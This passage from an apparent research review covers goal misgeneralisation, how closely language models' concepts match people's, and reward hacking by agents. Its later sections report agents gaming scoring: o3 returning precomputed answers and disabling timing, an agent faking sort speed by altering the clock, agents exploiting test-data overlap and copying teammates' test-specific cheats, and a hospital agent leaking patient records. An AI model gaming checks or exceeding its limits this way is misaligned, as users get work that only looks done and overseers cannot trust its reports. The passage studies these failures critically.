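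Agents that first learned to find a blue diamond and then a differently coloured cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although these no longer brought any reward. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage of training strengthened the preference for it, and the agent learned to value the new feature less than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain all this with a simple model. In a version that leaves out the effects features have on one another, each feature $i$ has a value $v_i$ to the agent and a salience $s_i$, which is how readily the network learns to value it. Training raises the total value of the goal's features to a fixed level $V$ and then stops having an effect. The features share the increase in proportion to their salience:

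$$\text{gain in } v_i = \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in \text{goal}} s_j}\,(V - v_{\text{goal}}).$$

As an invented example, suppose that $V$ is 9, every value starts at 0 and shapes are twice as salient as colours. An agent that trains on a red diamond learns to value red at 3 and diamonds at 6. When it then trains on a red cross, red already contributes 3, so only 6 is left to gain, of which red gets 2 and crosses get 4. The final values are 5 for red, 4 for crosses and 6 for diamonds. Crosses would have reached 6 if the agent had started with them. If it now meets a blue diamond and a blue cross, it will tend to go for the diamond, even though it trained on a cross more recently.

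The model resembles an old theory of animal conditioning, in which a bell that already predicts food makes it harder for an animal to learn about a light that comes on with the bell.

The full model has 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all the agents. Given only an agent's training history, it correctly predicted the agent's favourite in 87.71 per cent of pairs when Brown and Young counted reaching neither object as a possible outcome, and in 79.03 per cent when they compared the two objects alone. Those figures come from the data used to set the 57 numbers, but the model did almost as well on new training histories, where its average error rose from 0.151 to 0.153. Treating every outcome as equally likely gives an error of 0.368. A version given only the most recent goal had an error of 0.204. A version given all the goals but not their order did nearly as well as the full model, so an agent's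 earlier goals matter a good deal, usually more than their order.

These agents didn't settle on any one of the obvious concepts that fit their training. The red-cross agent could have learned *red*, *cross* or *red cross*, but what it acquired looks more like a set of weights on features, with no sharp line between things that count and things that don't. People's concepts also have typical and untypical members, but someone who asks a friend to fetch a red cross doesn't expect a blue one.

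### Is narrow training to blame?

A sceptic could say that these failures show very little. The coin was always at the end in training, so the agent had no chance to learn that the coin was the goal. On this view, it would have learned this with more varied training.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level could find them anywhere.

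But the original agent had already trained on 100,000 levels. These varied in almost everything except the one feature that mattered, and the designer had to identify that feature before a small correction could work. The Atari comparison also weakens the sceptic's case. People had seen only the original version of their game, and for minutes rather than the agents' 200 million frames. They could handle the changed versions because they already had concepts like *ball* and *car*. An agent that starts from nothing has to get those concepts from its training, so it needs variety much more than people do.

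Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, looked for a way to supply the right variety without knowing the shortcut in advance. They begin by showing why a few corrective levels may not be enough. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of training levels separates the shortcut from the intended goal, and returns (total rewards) run from 0 to 1. A policy that always follows the shortcut loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on these, so

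$$\text{best average return} - \text{shortcut's average return} \leq \alpha.$$

Training never reaches the exact optimum. If it stops when the agent's return is within 2 per cent of the best possible, and the intended goal and the shortcut lead to different behaviour in only 1 level in 100, the agent may still be following the shortcut.

Their alternative is to train on the levels where the agent does worst compared with what is possible there. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ is the gap between the best achievable return and its own:

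$$G(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \theta) - V(\pi, \theta).$$

Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose largest regret across levels is as small as possible. If the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest possible maximum regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in every level, however rare, which rules out any shortcut that loses more than $\varepsilon$ of reward in any level. In practice, a second program searches for high-regret levels and trains the agent on them. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, it has high regret in mazes where the cheese is away from the corner, so the program keeps choosing those mazes.

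Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared regret-based training with ordinary training in three kinds of maze. When the cheese was usually in the corner, ordinary training failed unless at least about 10 per cent of the levels had it elsewhere, while all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1 per cent. The best of them worked in all three kinds of maze even when only 1 training level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals, but it relied on a program that calculated the best possible return for each maze, which real projects lack.

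Without that program, the method has to estimate the best return from what the agent has achieved so far. In the keys-and-chests maze, these estimates were poor enough that one of the regret-based methods did worse than ordinary training. Estimating regret by comparing two agents can also fail. In a robot control experiment described by Dharna and colleagues, a program applied forces to two agents and earned reward for the difference between their scores. It apparently learned to tell the agents apart and pushed one of them harder. This widened the gap between their scores without teaching either agent much.

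The range of training situations does cause the problem, as the sceptic says, but that doesn't make it easy to fix. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the developer can produce the situations that would reveal a mistake, and that the reward is correct in them. Both conditions are easy to meet for cheese in a maze. For the household robot, the developer would need a simulated kitchen that sometimes contains eggs, and a reward that changes when one breaks. A developer who had thought only of glass and china might leave out both, and then no search through the simulated kitchens would reveal the mistake.

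### From small games to larger systems

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists goal misgeneralisation among the ways people could lose control of advanced AI, because a system could behave as intended throughout training and safety testing and then pursue a different goal in use. The experiments with coins and cheese support part of this. They show that a correct reward isn't enough, because two goals can earn the same reward in every training situation, whatever the size of the network.

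Small games can't show how often this happens in larger systems or which shortcuts those systems learn. The share of corrective levels an agent needed ranged from 2 per cent or less in CoinRun to about 10 per cent in two of the mazes, so these results don't give a general threshold. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one run for each training history, and they mention research suggesting that much longer training might make agents rely less on the easiest features. Abdel Sadek and colleagues expect more capable systems to be better at finding the situations that expose a shortcut, which would make regret-based training more effective as AI improves. This is reasonable, but their mazes don't test it. None of these experiments shows what happens when agents have far more experience, as the systems that mastered Go and chess did.

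The biggest difference is that a language model, unlike the agents in these experiments, already has a great deal of information about coins before it earns its first reward. This could make the intended goal easier to learn, since training can build on that information. But if the coin is always at the end of the level, going to the end earns the same reward as going to the coin, so a system could learn to go to the end even if it knows what a coin is.

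## How closely do language models' concepts match people's?

A language model can define a coin as a small metal disc used as money, but it may not group coins with the same things people do, treat the same coins as typical, or recognise a coin when it matters. Researchers have tested abilities like these separately, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Which things go together

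The best evidence for a match comes from the odd-one-out task. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked two models to make the same choices people had faced in the collection Avitan and Golan used. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs, while ChatGPT-3.5, which couldn't take images, received a short description of each object.

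From each system's choices, Du and colleagues worked out 66 numbers for every object, none of them negative. Each number is the object's weight on one dimension, and two objects are similar if they have large weights on the same dimensions:

$$S_{ij} = \sum_{d=1}^{66} x_{id}\,x_{jd}$$

The program that fits these weights receives only the choices, not labels such as "animal" or "food". To find out what a dimension stood for, the researchers looked at the objects with the largest weights on it. An almond has most of its weight on a food dimension, and a satellite on dimensions for electronics and flying.

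Many of the models' dimensions, including those for animals, food, technology and transport, resembled the ones behind people's choices. Of Gemini's 66 dimensions, 42 correlated above 0.4 with a human one, as did 31 of ChatGPT's. Du and colleagues also used the weights to sort 1,112 of the objects into 18 everyday categories. They sorted 83 per cent correctly with ChatGPT's weights, 78 per cent with Gemini's and 87 per cent with people's, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

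People had dimensions for red, white and black that both models lacked. The models tended to have narrower categories, such as vegetables, livestock and frozen treats. ChatGPT's descriptions didn't give the colours in the photographs, which explains part of the gap, but this doesn't explain Gemini's results because Gemini was given the photographs. People's choices also depended on more dimensions at once. Using 7 to 13 dimensions per object predicted people's choices nearly as well as using all of them, while 3 to 8 were enough for ChatGPT and 2 to 10 for Gemini.

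Both models are obsolete, but later work has found a similar partial match. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), LLaMA3-70B's internal representations predicted people's odd-one-out choices, though less well than the agreement among people would allow. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* compares vision networks that differ only in their training goal. Some learned to give category labels, while others learned to reproduce a language model's embeddings, the lists of numbers it uses to represent words and texts. The second kind better matched people's judgements of how similar scenes are. Language models therefore seem to capture relations that people use to judge similarity and that category labels leave out.

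### Typical birds and the cost of a category

Robins and penguins are both birds, but people find robins more typical. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) looked for such differences in typicality in more than 40 models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen with up to 72 billion parameters. For comparison, they digitised people's ratings of 1,049 items in 34 categories from three classic 1970s studies, two of them by Rosch.

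A program first sorted the models' embeddings into as many clusters as there were human categories. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, agreement with the human categories averaged about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a small and much older model, reached 0.60.

To test typicality, researchers ranked words such as "robin" and "penguin" by how close their embeddings were to that of "bird", then compared the ranking with people's typicality ratings. The rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.15 for most of the newer models that generate text. The embeddings group penguins with other birds but barely reflect that penguins are atypical.

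Shani and colleagues explain the difference by a trade-off that any system of categories faces. With a few broad categories there is little to keep track of, but each will contain things that aren't much alike. Many narrow categories have the opposite problem. To score a set of categories $C$ for items $X$, they add the two costs:

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{i \in c}\lVert e_i - \bar{e}_c\rVert^2$$

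The first term is the number of bits of information that an item's category gives about which item it is:

$$I(X;C) = \log_2|X| - \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c \in C}|c|\log_2|c|$$

The second term is the spread within categories, measured as the average squared distance between an item's embedding $e_i$ and the centre of its category, $\bar{e}_c$. Shani and colleagues set the weight $\beta$ to 1. A lower total means a more efficient system.

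Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model represents each animal by a single number. The robin and the sparrow are at 0, while the penguin and the seal are at 4 because texts about both mention ice and fish. Grouping the animals by these numbers gives a first term of 1 bit and a spread of 0, for a total of 1. People instead group the penguin with the other two birds and leave the seal on its own. This lowers the first term to 0.81 but raises the spread to 2.67, for a total of 3.48. The human grouping scores much worse, even though only that grouping lets someone infer that penguins lay eggs.

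In the actual data, the models' clusters also scored better than people's categories, whatever the number of clusters. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress more aggressively, while people accept inefficient categories because these help them generalise and reason about causes.

This conclusion may be right, but the scores are weak evidence for it. The clustering program forms groups to make the spread as small as possible, and spread is one of the two terms in the score. Human categories such as *bird* weren't designed to minimise distances in Llama's embeddings, so the clusters would have an advantage even if the model's concepts were very close to ours. The models that compressed more also didn't do better on MMLU, a large set of exam-style questions.

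The typicality result doesn't have this problem, but it comes from the models' embeddings rather than their responses, and the two can give different results. For the vision-language model Qwen2-VL, Du and colleagues found that people's similarity judgements had a correlation of 0.70 with the model's choices but only 0.42 with similarity measured from its internal image features. For Llama 3.1, the correlations were 0.51 and 0.49. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found that people's concepts had much the same structure whether they listed features, picked the odd one out or rated pairs, while the structure of GPT-3-era models' concepts changed with the task. So a low score on one measure doesn't show that a model can't tell a typical bird from an untypical one.

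### Explaining a concept and using it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model's correct explanation of a concept doesn't show that the model can apply it. A person who can explain exactly what a haiku is, by contrast, can usually recognise one. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, but then failed to produce a rhyme where the scheme needed one. When the researchers asked about the result, it answered that the words didn't rhyme.

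They call such cases potemkins, after the fake villages of the legend, and define them as follows. Let $\mathcal{X}$ be all the pieces of text relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation $f$ marks each of them as valid or invalid, and $f^*$ is the correct interpretation. People can misunderstand a concept in only a limited number of ways, so their possible interpretations form a fairly small set $\mathcal{F}_h$. A keystone is a minimal set of questions $S$ that no misunderstanding in $\mathcal{F}_h$ can get through:

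$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

A model has potemkin understanding if it answers everything in $S$ correctly but its interpretation still differs from $f^*$ somewhere else.

Mancoridis and colleagues used definitions as keystones for 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as analogy, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. They tested Llama-3.3, Claude-3.5, GPT-4o, Gemini-2.0, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The table gives the failure rates for concepts that a model had defined correctly.

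| Task | Average rate | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify: is this an example of the concept? | 0.55 | 0.47 (DeepSeek-R1) | 0.66 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate: write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 0.23 (Claude-3.5) | 0.62 (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit: change a text so that it becomes, or stops being, an example | 0.40 | 0.29 (Claude-3.5) | 0.52 (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

Random guessing gets half of the classification questions right, so Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate to make 1 mean chance. A reported rate of 0.55 therefore means that the models got a little over a quarter of the answers wrong.

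A model might fail because it has a stable but mistaken concept, or because it has no stable concept at all. To tell these apart, the researchers had each model write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query which it was. A model with a peculiar but consistent concept of slant rhyme would label its own examples as slant rhymes. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance, GPT-4o scored 0.64 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.04. DeepSeek-R1 still failed many of the other tasks, so its mistakes look more like stable misunderstandings, or disagreements with the human graders, than a lack of stable concepts.

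All these models are old, and current ones probably make far fewer such mistakes, so the rates shouldn't be read as estimates for agents in use today.

### People also define better than they apply

One objection is that people also define concepts correctly and then fail to apply them. A student can define the sunk cost fallacy and still sit through a terrible film because the ticket was expensive. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that their tasks aren't too hard for people, and give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. But they didn't give people the same questions, so we don't know how large the gap between defining and applying a concept would be for people. It might be large for psychological biases, where the models had to judge posts from a Reddit forum about overreacting.

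They also concede that one definition may not be enough to show understanding. A teacher might not believe a student understands the quadratic formula until the student has used it a few times. But when they added correct classifications to the keystone, the models that passed did only modestly better on further questions.

People can often use words like "knowledge" and "fragile" easily but find them hard to define, which is the opposite of the models' gap. The children Carey studied had a gap like the models', since they recited number words before they understood them, but their failures were consistent with one another. Mancoridis and colleagues make the same point about someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables. All of that person's haikus will be wrong in the same way, so a teacher can spot the misunderstanding from one or two of them. GPT-4o's mistakes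 were less consistent, which is better evidence that it differs from people than the failure rates are.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Grid puzzles make it easy to study whether a model that gets the right answer is using the intended concept. In the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced simpler ARC puzzles organised around concepts such as *inside and outside* or *same and different*. People did far better than machines on these puzzles at the time.

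Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave 480 of these puzzles to three later models and asked each for its rule as well as its answer. They then judged whether the rule captured the intended concept, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or was wrong. People saw the grids as pictures, while the models received them as tables of numbers, with a number from 0 to 9 for each colour, and could run code.

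| Solver | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

o3 had caught up with people in accuracy, but models sometimes used rules that didn't match the intended concept. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer for the new grid. The colour numbers were an arbitrary code, so the rule had nothing to do with *top* and *bottom*. In another puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occurred least often and take the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

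A model may not have used the rule it stated, but the two seem to match here, since the answer followed from the stated rule in over 90 per cent of the cases that Beger and colleagues checked. The comparison with people is less certain, because about 19 per cent of the rules behind people's correct answers were missing or too unclear to judge, and people who had to work from tables of numbers might take shortcuts similar to the models'. When the researchers ran the models three times on 48 puzzles, the rule fell into the same class every time in only a little over half of the cases.

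When the models received pictures instead of numbers, accuracy fell sharply, to 29.2 per cent for o3 and 5.8 per cent for Gemini. However, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of the puzzles and Gemini for 23.5 per cent. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could identify the right concept and still give the wrong answer. Judging the models by accuracy alone therefore overestimates their grasp of the concepts when they work from numbers and underestimates it when they work from pictures.

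*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Qwen3.5, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS, on 1,600 new puzzles. Each puzzle had three worked examples and ten test grids, so a rule that worked by luck on one grid would probably fail on another. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 per cent of the grids right. It solved at least one grid in 93 per cent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 per cent.

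If the model's mistakes had fallen at random, it would have solved all ten grids in only about 1 per cent of puzzles, so it probably found a reliable rule in many cases. In most of the others, it may have had a partial rule or sometimes misapplied the right one, and the scores don't distinguish between these.

Qwen3.5-27B did much better with some concepts than others. It scored 83 per cent on *centre* and 73 per cent on *above and below*, but 40 per cent on *order*, 36 per cent on *same and different* and 33 per cent on *count*. Mondorf and colleagues suggest that the low counting score may partly reflect the unusual way their puzzles displayed the counts. They tested only models that anyone can download, so the strongest models of 2026 may do better.

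Mondorf and colleagues also recorded the model's internal activity after the three worked examples and compared the patterns for different puzzles. Two puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, had closer patterns than two with different operations 73.4 per cent of the time (chance is 50). For puzzles with the same concept, such as *inside and outside*, the figure at the same layer was 64.5 per cent. The model's activity therefore reflects the operation more than the concept the puzzle was designed around. An independent annotator could identify the intended concept in almost 97 per cent of the puzzles, but nobody has checked whether people solving the puzzles would also group them by operation. Mondorf and colleagues haven't tested whether the model uses this grouping to find its answers.

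### Do tests made for people work on models?

An exam can cover a whole subject in 20 questions because its writers know how students misunderstand it. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that the same exam is a valid test of a model only if models misunderstand things in the same ways as people, or $\mathcal{F}_l = \mathcal{F}_h$, where $\mathcal{F}_l$ and $\mathcal{F}_h$ are the sets of interpretations open to models and to people. Strictly, it is enough that a model with any of the mistaken interpretations open to it would fail the exam, even if the two sets differ. But nobody has a list of those interpretations, so a good mark is weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a student.

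University of Auckland's *Blindspots in AI vision revealed in study* (2026) describes how researchers gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini clinical tests of human vision. The models were excellent at recognising objects but bad at comparing the lengths of lines. A clinician would be unlikely to check whether a patient who could name every object in the room could also tell a long line from a short one.

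Differences in difficulty probably explain part of the gap between defining concepts and applying them. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports on a paper in *Nature* which found that contradictory claims about AI reasoning come from tests that demand different levels of the same abilities. Describing a Shakespearean sonnet is easier than writing one in iambic pentameter, so a model that can do only the first may have reached its limit. Difficulty doesn't explain why Gemini sorted shapes by colour number, since finding the top and bottom objects is no harder.

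Both views give reason to test a concept in several ways. *PotARCin* (2026) does this for grid puzzles, testing a model's grasp of each rule on five dimensions instead of only asking it to transform a new grid. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, recommends asking which concrete tasks a system can reliably perform. Lin thinks it is a mistake to dismiss models as parrots or to treat fluent language as a sign of a humanlike mind.

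### Which parts of a concept match

Language models come closest to people in sorting ordinary things into broad kinds and in explaining what words mean. Even models from 2023 grouped animals, food and vehicles much as people do. Models match people less well in the features they rely on when nobody tells them what to attend to. They use colour less than people do, and in puzzles they more often rely on accidental patterns. It is still unclear whether they share people's sense of what is typical, because the poor results come from embeddings. Models apply concepts less reliably than they explain them, and the size of the gap depends on the model, the concept and the form of the question.

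A shopkeeper who asks an agent to define *complaint* is therefore testing what it does best. A more useful test would be to have the agent pick out the complaints from 50 old emails, including a few sarcastic thank-you notes and some polite messages from customers who want their money back.

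## Do language-based agents act on the concepts they can explain?

Suppose a shop's website adds up orders wrongly, and a developer tells a coding agent to "make the tests pass". A test is a short program that runs the website's code on an example, such as an order for two mugs at £4 each, and checks that the total is £8. The developer wants the agent to repair the code, but the agent could also make the tests pass by rewriting them, or by adding a line that returns £8 whenever someone orders two mugs.

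Unlike the CoinRun agent, which couldn't answer questions about its goal, a language-based agent can usually explain what "make the tests pass" means and why rewriting a test doesn't count. If it rewrites the test anyway, it probably doesn't lack the concept altogether, but the behavior could still have several causes.

### Four causes of the same wrong action

The agent may misinterpret the concept. For example, it may infer that the developer needs a clean report for a meeting and doesn't mind how the agent gets the tests to pass.

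An agent may fail to recognise a case of a concept it can explain. For example, it can state that it shouldn't alter the tests, but then edit a list of prices without detecting that the tests take their expected answers from that list. This resembles potemkin understanding, in which a model defines a concept correctly and then misapplies it.

The developer told the agent at the start to leave the tests alone, but 300 steps later that instruction is a tiny part of a long record and may no longer affect what the agent does.

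Or it may know that the developer wouldn't want this and do it anyway, since understanding a rule doesn't guarantee caring about it.

| Cause | How to check | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads the concept | Ask beforehand whether rewriting a test would count | It says yes |
| Fails to recognise the case | Show the change to a fresh copy of the agent and ask whether it alters a test | It says no, until someone points out the connection |
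| Loses the instruction | Repeat the instruction just before the relevant step | The wrong action stops |
| Knows and does otherwise | Make all three checks | It gives the right answers, has just read the instruction, and still does it |

If an agent admits afterwards that its action was wrong, it may have noticed only because somebody asked. What it wrote before acting is better evidence of what it understood at the time, though written reasoning can leave out what really led to the action.

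Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) draw similar distinctions in *The Shadow Self*. One of their examples of a malfunction is an agent that refuses to open an emergency door for someone trapped by a fire, because it misapplies a policy that allows it to override the lock to save a life. They also count tool faults as malfunctions, such as a bad update that sends a request to the wrong function, though these faults have nothing to do with the agent's concepts. They reserve "intrinsic" misalignment for harmful choices that a working agent makes on harmless instructions. In their example, a hospital assistant under time pressure sends patient records to an outside service to process them faster. They tested 21 agents and found that such choices were common. However, they assume that the agent is working properly. If the hospital assistant didn't recognise the upload as a breach of confidentiality,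 its failure is more like the emergency door case.

### Models that exploit the scoring

The best-known evidence that models can know what a user wants and do something else is *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, which tests what AI models can do on their own. "Reward hacking" means getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. In one test, OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. Instead, it wrote code that found and returned the correct answer the scoring program had already computed. The code also disabled a step that the scorer needed to time the program properly. METR asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time.

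On another task, METR added an instruction to solve the problem in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. This made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to exploit the scoring in most of its 20 runs with each wording. METR looked at the first plan o3 produced, when o3 had had little time to lose track of the instruction. When the prompt said that the work would help scientists and have real consequences, o3 planned an exploit in 14 of 20 runs, though METR acknowledges that o3 may have recognized that the story was made up.

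Together these results make a good case that o3 sometimes knew what the user wanted and did something else. The case would be stronger if the questions and the added instructions had been about the same task. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results* describes ten runs of o3 on a task about speeding up a training script. A second model judged that o3 had exploited the scoring in every run. o3's visible comments included "Real training is unnecessary for scoring", which suggests that it could tell the real job from what the scorer checked, although the author suspected that it hadn't understood the task.

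Not all of METR's cases fit this pattern. On some tasks, o3 reliably said that its exploits were what the user wanted, which looks more like misreading the request. One task allowed only a few programming operations, and models often used forbidden ones. METR couldn't tell whether they had forgotten the rule or were breaking it for a better score, so this is only weak evidence of forgetting. METR's account contains no other evidence that models forgot an instruction.

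How often o3 did this also depended heavily on the task. METR found exploits in 0.7 per cent of runs on one large set of tasks, but in every run on one task from another set. In the second set, the model could see the whole scoring program, which made the scoring easier to exploit and may have prompted it to try.

An agent in *CS2881r Week 8 When Agents Prefer Hacking to Failure*, a course experiment, described its exploit before carrying it out. It had to sort a list within a time limit it had decided it couldn't meet, so it planned to alter the program's clock to make the sorting appear a thousand times faster. "It's deceptive, but the prompt encourages creativity," it wrote. It used the word "deceptive" without being asked, so no question could have suggested the word. But it also cited part of the prompt that seemed to allow deception, so it may have partly misread what the user wanted.

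### Noticing a shortcut without objecting to it

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents prediction problems with a shortcut that they were free to ignore. One kind of problem resembles predicting customers' spending when the same customers appear in both the practice data and the public test. The agent could learn what makes people spend more, or it could look up each customer's past average. Looking up the average gives a better public score but is useless on the hidden test, which uses new customers.

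Two of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, also served as judges, and on average they found that the final solution exploited a shortcut in 57.1 per cent of runs. A judge from outside the seven found 59.5 per cent. In half of the runs, the agents had a rule that warned against such shortcuts, including overlap between the practice and test data. The rule lowered the rate only from 60.2 to 54.0 per cent, and GPT-5.4 accounted for most of the improvement. In a smaller comparison, asking agents to assess the validity of each experiment as they recorded it made no difference.

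Another model read the runs that both judges had classed as reward hacking, looking for signs that the agent was aware of what it was doing. It found such signs in at least 88 per cent of these runs for six of the seven agents. Awareness here includes merely naming the shortcut, so this result is not equivalent to o3's ten "no" answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9 per cent of its reward-hacking runs and questioned its validity in only 1.1 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7 per cent of its own but still submitted the solution.

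So Sonnet often seems to have known that using the pattern was wrong, while DeepSeek seems to have noticed the pattern and thought that using it was good work. DeepSeek's view makes some sense without the added rule, because the instructions asked for the lowest possible error, and a company that only makes predictions about existing customers would want the lookup. This reasoning doesn't apply to the runs with the rule, where DeepSeek used shortcuts slightly more often.

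### Cheating that spreads between agents

The same model can follow a rule in one setting and break it in another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test had a wrong expected answer, so correct code failed it. Vaid told the agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of which used one model, gpt-5.6-luna.

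When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of everyone's code, with each piece labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. Since agents nearly always followed the rule when they worked alone, they must have had most of what they needed to apply it, so a missing concept is a poor explanation for the change.

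"Cheating" is Vaid's word, though, and the agents don't seem to have applied it to themselves. Vaid counted code as cheating if it named particular test inputs, broke the rules by adjusting a value to satisfy a test, or changed the test file. Agents that copied a cheat often said they did so because it had been accepted. One wrote that "past team records suggest this approach was deemed acceptable". Whereas o3 said that its plan went against the user's intention, this agent sounds more as if it had changed its mind about what the rule allows. Even without a cheat to copy, 30 of 68 lone agents cheated after reading a sentence saying that code is accepted when it passes the visible tests, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that weren't shown the sentence.

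But permission can't explain all of the cheating. When a line in the file said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, 68 per cent of agents still copied the cheat, down from 96 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated. Vaid suggests that a cheat also shows agents how to pass the faulty test, which no honest solution could do. An agent that copies a cheat it has just seen penalised is unlikely to think it has permission, so these agents are more likely to have known they shouldn't cheat and done it anyway. Asking them, as METR asked o3, would help to settle whether they knew.

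When the cheat had no label, a teammate's chat message reminding agents of the rule and pointing out the faulty test cut the number of cheats from 54 to 18 out of 84. Some agents may have stopped giving the rule much weight until someone repeated it, or they may have responded to learning that a colleague objected. When the file had already labelled the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning.

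Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. None of the code was labelled "accepted", but 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others. When these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating carried over more within a single conversation, where 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that hadn't.

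Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these experiments. In all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test instead. Vaid notes that *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' exploits far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so a model's good record in one setting may not carry over to others.

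### Robots that plan one thing and do another

A coding agent writes its explanations and its programs in much the same way, but a robot also has to turn words into movements. In *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) give the example of a robot that correctly plans to pick up a bag of crisps but crushes the crisps in its grip. They distinguish this failure from one in which a robot's actions contradict its own plan.

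*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that didn't always follow its own written plans. Told to put soup and butter in a basket, it wrote that it needed to pick up the soup, but took the cream cheese instead. On familiar tasks in simulation, its written plans were always right and most failures came from its movements. The researchers had the robot generate ten possible sequences of movements, simulated the results, and used another model to find one that matched the plan. This raised success on familiar tasks to between 94 and 97 per cent. The robot could therefore often produce the right movements but didn't reliably choose them.

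In another robot model, the written reasoning had more control over the robot's actions. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers gave the robot an instruction that named the wrong objects, but replaced its reasoning with what it would have written for the correct instruction. This recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success rate lost to the wrong instruction.

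In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether robots follow instructions by leaving the scene unchanged and asking for a different object that was in plain view and within reach. With real robots, one model picked up the newly requested object in 5.8 per cent of trials and the object from the original instruction in 74.2 per cent. For a second model, the figures were 3.3 and 90.8 per cent. Yet probes could identify the newly requested object from the models' internal activity with high accuracy.

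The robots did respond to language. When the researchers replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, the first model still did the original task 64.9 per cent of the time in simulated scenes that each had a usual target. In tasks where only the words determined the goal, it succeeded 11.7 per cent of the time. If a scene always comes with the same task in training, the robot doesn't need the instruction, much as the CoinRun agent didn't need the coin. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, gave six robot models an empty instruction. All six started moving in every trial, and five often completed a task that nobody had asked for.

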